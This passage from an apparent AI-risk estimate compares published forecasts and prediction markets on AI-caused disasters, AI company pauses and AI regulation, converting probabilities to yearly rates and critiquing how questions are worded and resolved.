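The estimate's largest omission is a backlash that happens without a disaster. Jacob Coxon's warning on leaving Anthropic drew 142 million views on X within 36 hours, and Axios reported that AI companies most feared both parties rushing to slow or stop AI. Earlier warnings had less effect, according to Fortune (2026), because when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, data centres were not yet a political issue and there was no public backlash for him to build on. If such a backlash has even a 10% chance of changing AI development within two years, which is another assumption, it is about ten times as likely to do so as an AI-caused failure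 at a bank or utility.

### Published forecasts of AI disasters

Others have published forecasts about parts of the chain, though they count different events. Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, hosts *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. Manifold, a site where people trade on questions with play money, hosts *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses or 100*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in past forecasting contests. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is narrower and has already resolved.

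| What exactly is forecast | Probability | What the forecaster stands to gain | How it resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: misconfigured AI shuts down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028 | None | Publicity for its reports and conferences | No stated rule or judge |
| Insiders quoted by Axios: a major event within six to twelve months | None | Influence over later laws | No stated rule or judge |
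| Metaculus: an AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032 | 80% (November 2025) | A record of accuracy | Site applies the question's rules |
| Manifold: AI directly causes $1 billion of losses or 100 deaths by the end of 2028 | 53% (July 2025) | Play money | The question's author decides |
| Forecasting Research Institute: an AI-driven event causes 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% | Little from a high or low answer | Thresholds are clear, but a "no" must wait until 2050 |
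| RAND Forecasting Initiative: a state-linked, AI-enabled cyberattack disrupts G20 infrastructure before July 2026 | 4% | A record of accuracy | Resolved "no" under detailed rules |

Gartner's forecast is the hardest to check. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, and "shut down" could cover one regional grid for an hour or a whole country for a week. CybersecAsia points out that the forecast came from a press release, which doesn't disclose the full method as a formal study would. The forecast also fits only the narrow reading, because it covers misconfigurations and not attacks by hackers.

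The insiders' forecast has a deadline of October 2027, but nobody has said what would count as a major event, so they could claim success after a modest outage. Because they are anonymous, they would face no consequences for being wrong, and lawmakers who expect a disaster are more likely to listen to the insiders' companies.

### How much the definitions matter

Small differences in wording produce very different probabilities. A harder version of the Metaculus question requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. In November 2025, Metaculus users gave it a 40% probability, half the figure for the easier version. An older copy showed 25% from only 36 forecasters, so a few new forecasters can change the number a lot.

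Yearly rates make these forecasts easier to compare. If the rate is constant, a chance *p* over *T* years implies −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* events a year. The 80% forecast over about six years gives 0.27 events a year, and the 40% forecast gives 0.09. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave their event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying that by the chance of it ever happening gives about 16% by 2031, or roughly 0.03 events a year.

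The middle case above uses 0.06 AI-caused failures a year for the United States alone, which is higher than the experts' worldwide rate. The experts were estimating a different event, though. A blackout can cut off 10 million people for 12 hours without killing 50 of them or costing $100 billion. Still, they most often named errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks as the likely source. The comparison gives no reason to think that the middle case is too low, but the Metaculus figures show that other forecasters might think it is.

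The Manifold prices need more caution. In the July 2025 copy, the chance of a disaster rose by only 2 points between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, then by 16 points in 2030. There is no obvious reason for 2030 to be so much more dangerous than 2029, so the prices probably reflect a few scattered trades. The market's rules are better than its prices because they exclude ordinary software bugs and require that the incident would not have happened without AI. In May, a separate Manifold market, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident that causes over*, gave a 25% chance of a loss of control in 2026 costing more than $100 million, excluding misuse by people.

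An expert survey can look much more alarming. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, and gave dangerous AI capabilities 21.5%. In the survey, a catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm.

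The figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. The figures also assume that companies and governments take no further precautions. They can't be combined as if the risks were independent, because the risks overlap heavily, and a single cyberattack could count under several of them. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but overlap makes the chance lower.

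### What the resolved questions show

Three questions about AI cyberattacks have resolved, all "no". The RAND question set a low threshold for damage (a two-hour outage or a $1 million loss could qualify) but required an attacker with ties to a government. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and Metaculus users gave it about 1%. They gave almost 0% to *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (Metaculus, 2023), which had the same deadline.

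The forecasters were right each time, but this is weak evidence of skill. If the three events were independent and each had a 20% chance of happening, there would still have been about an even chance that none of them happened. All three questions also closed before the attacks of summer and autumn 2026.

Forecasts of a change in AI development have a more mixed record. In June 2026, traders gave a 13% chance that a major AI company would pause any research, training or development for safety reasons before 2027, according to Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. OpenAI's pause in August seems to meet that description. Metaculus users gave a 2.5% chance to a much stricter earlier question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024), which required a pause of *all* training runs above a certain size before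 2026. A forecast that AI companies will "pause" is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies what they have to stop.

Traders were more optimistic about new laws. In March, traders on Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* gave a 32% chance to a federal law restricting how companies build, train or use large language models. In May, traders on BetaPoly's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* gave 27%, with about $98,000 traded. None of the summer's main AI safety bills had passed by late November, so both questions will probably resolve "no". In September 2025, Metaculus users gave 35% to a federal requirement for AI safety checks before 20 January 2029, including one imposed by executive order. That forecast may be more useful for *d* because it covers a longer period.

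Very few forecasts cover how people will react. Manifold's *[MIT AI Risk Initiative] Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by* covers blame, but deaths in driverless cars can add up to 1,000 over many years, so it could resolve "yes" without a disaster. State of AI predicted that an AI attack would lead to an emergency debate at the United Nations or NATO. By July 2026 it had judged the prediction unmet, because Anthropic's disclosure of an AI-run spying campaign had led to letters from Congress and agency briefings but no such debate.

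None of these questions covers whether opinion would stay changed after an AI disaster, although *o* is the input that affects the third case most. A question could settle this by naming a poll in advance. For example, a year after an official inquiry blames AI for a failure over the threshold, will the share of Americans who tell Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI be at least 5 points above the earlier trend?
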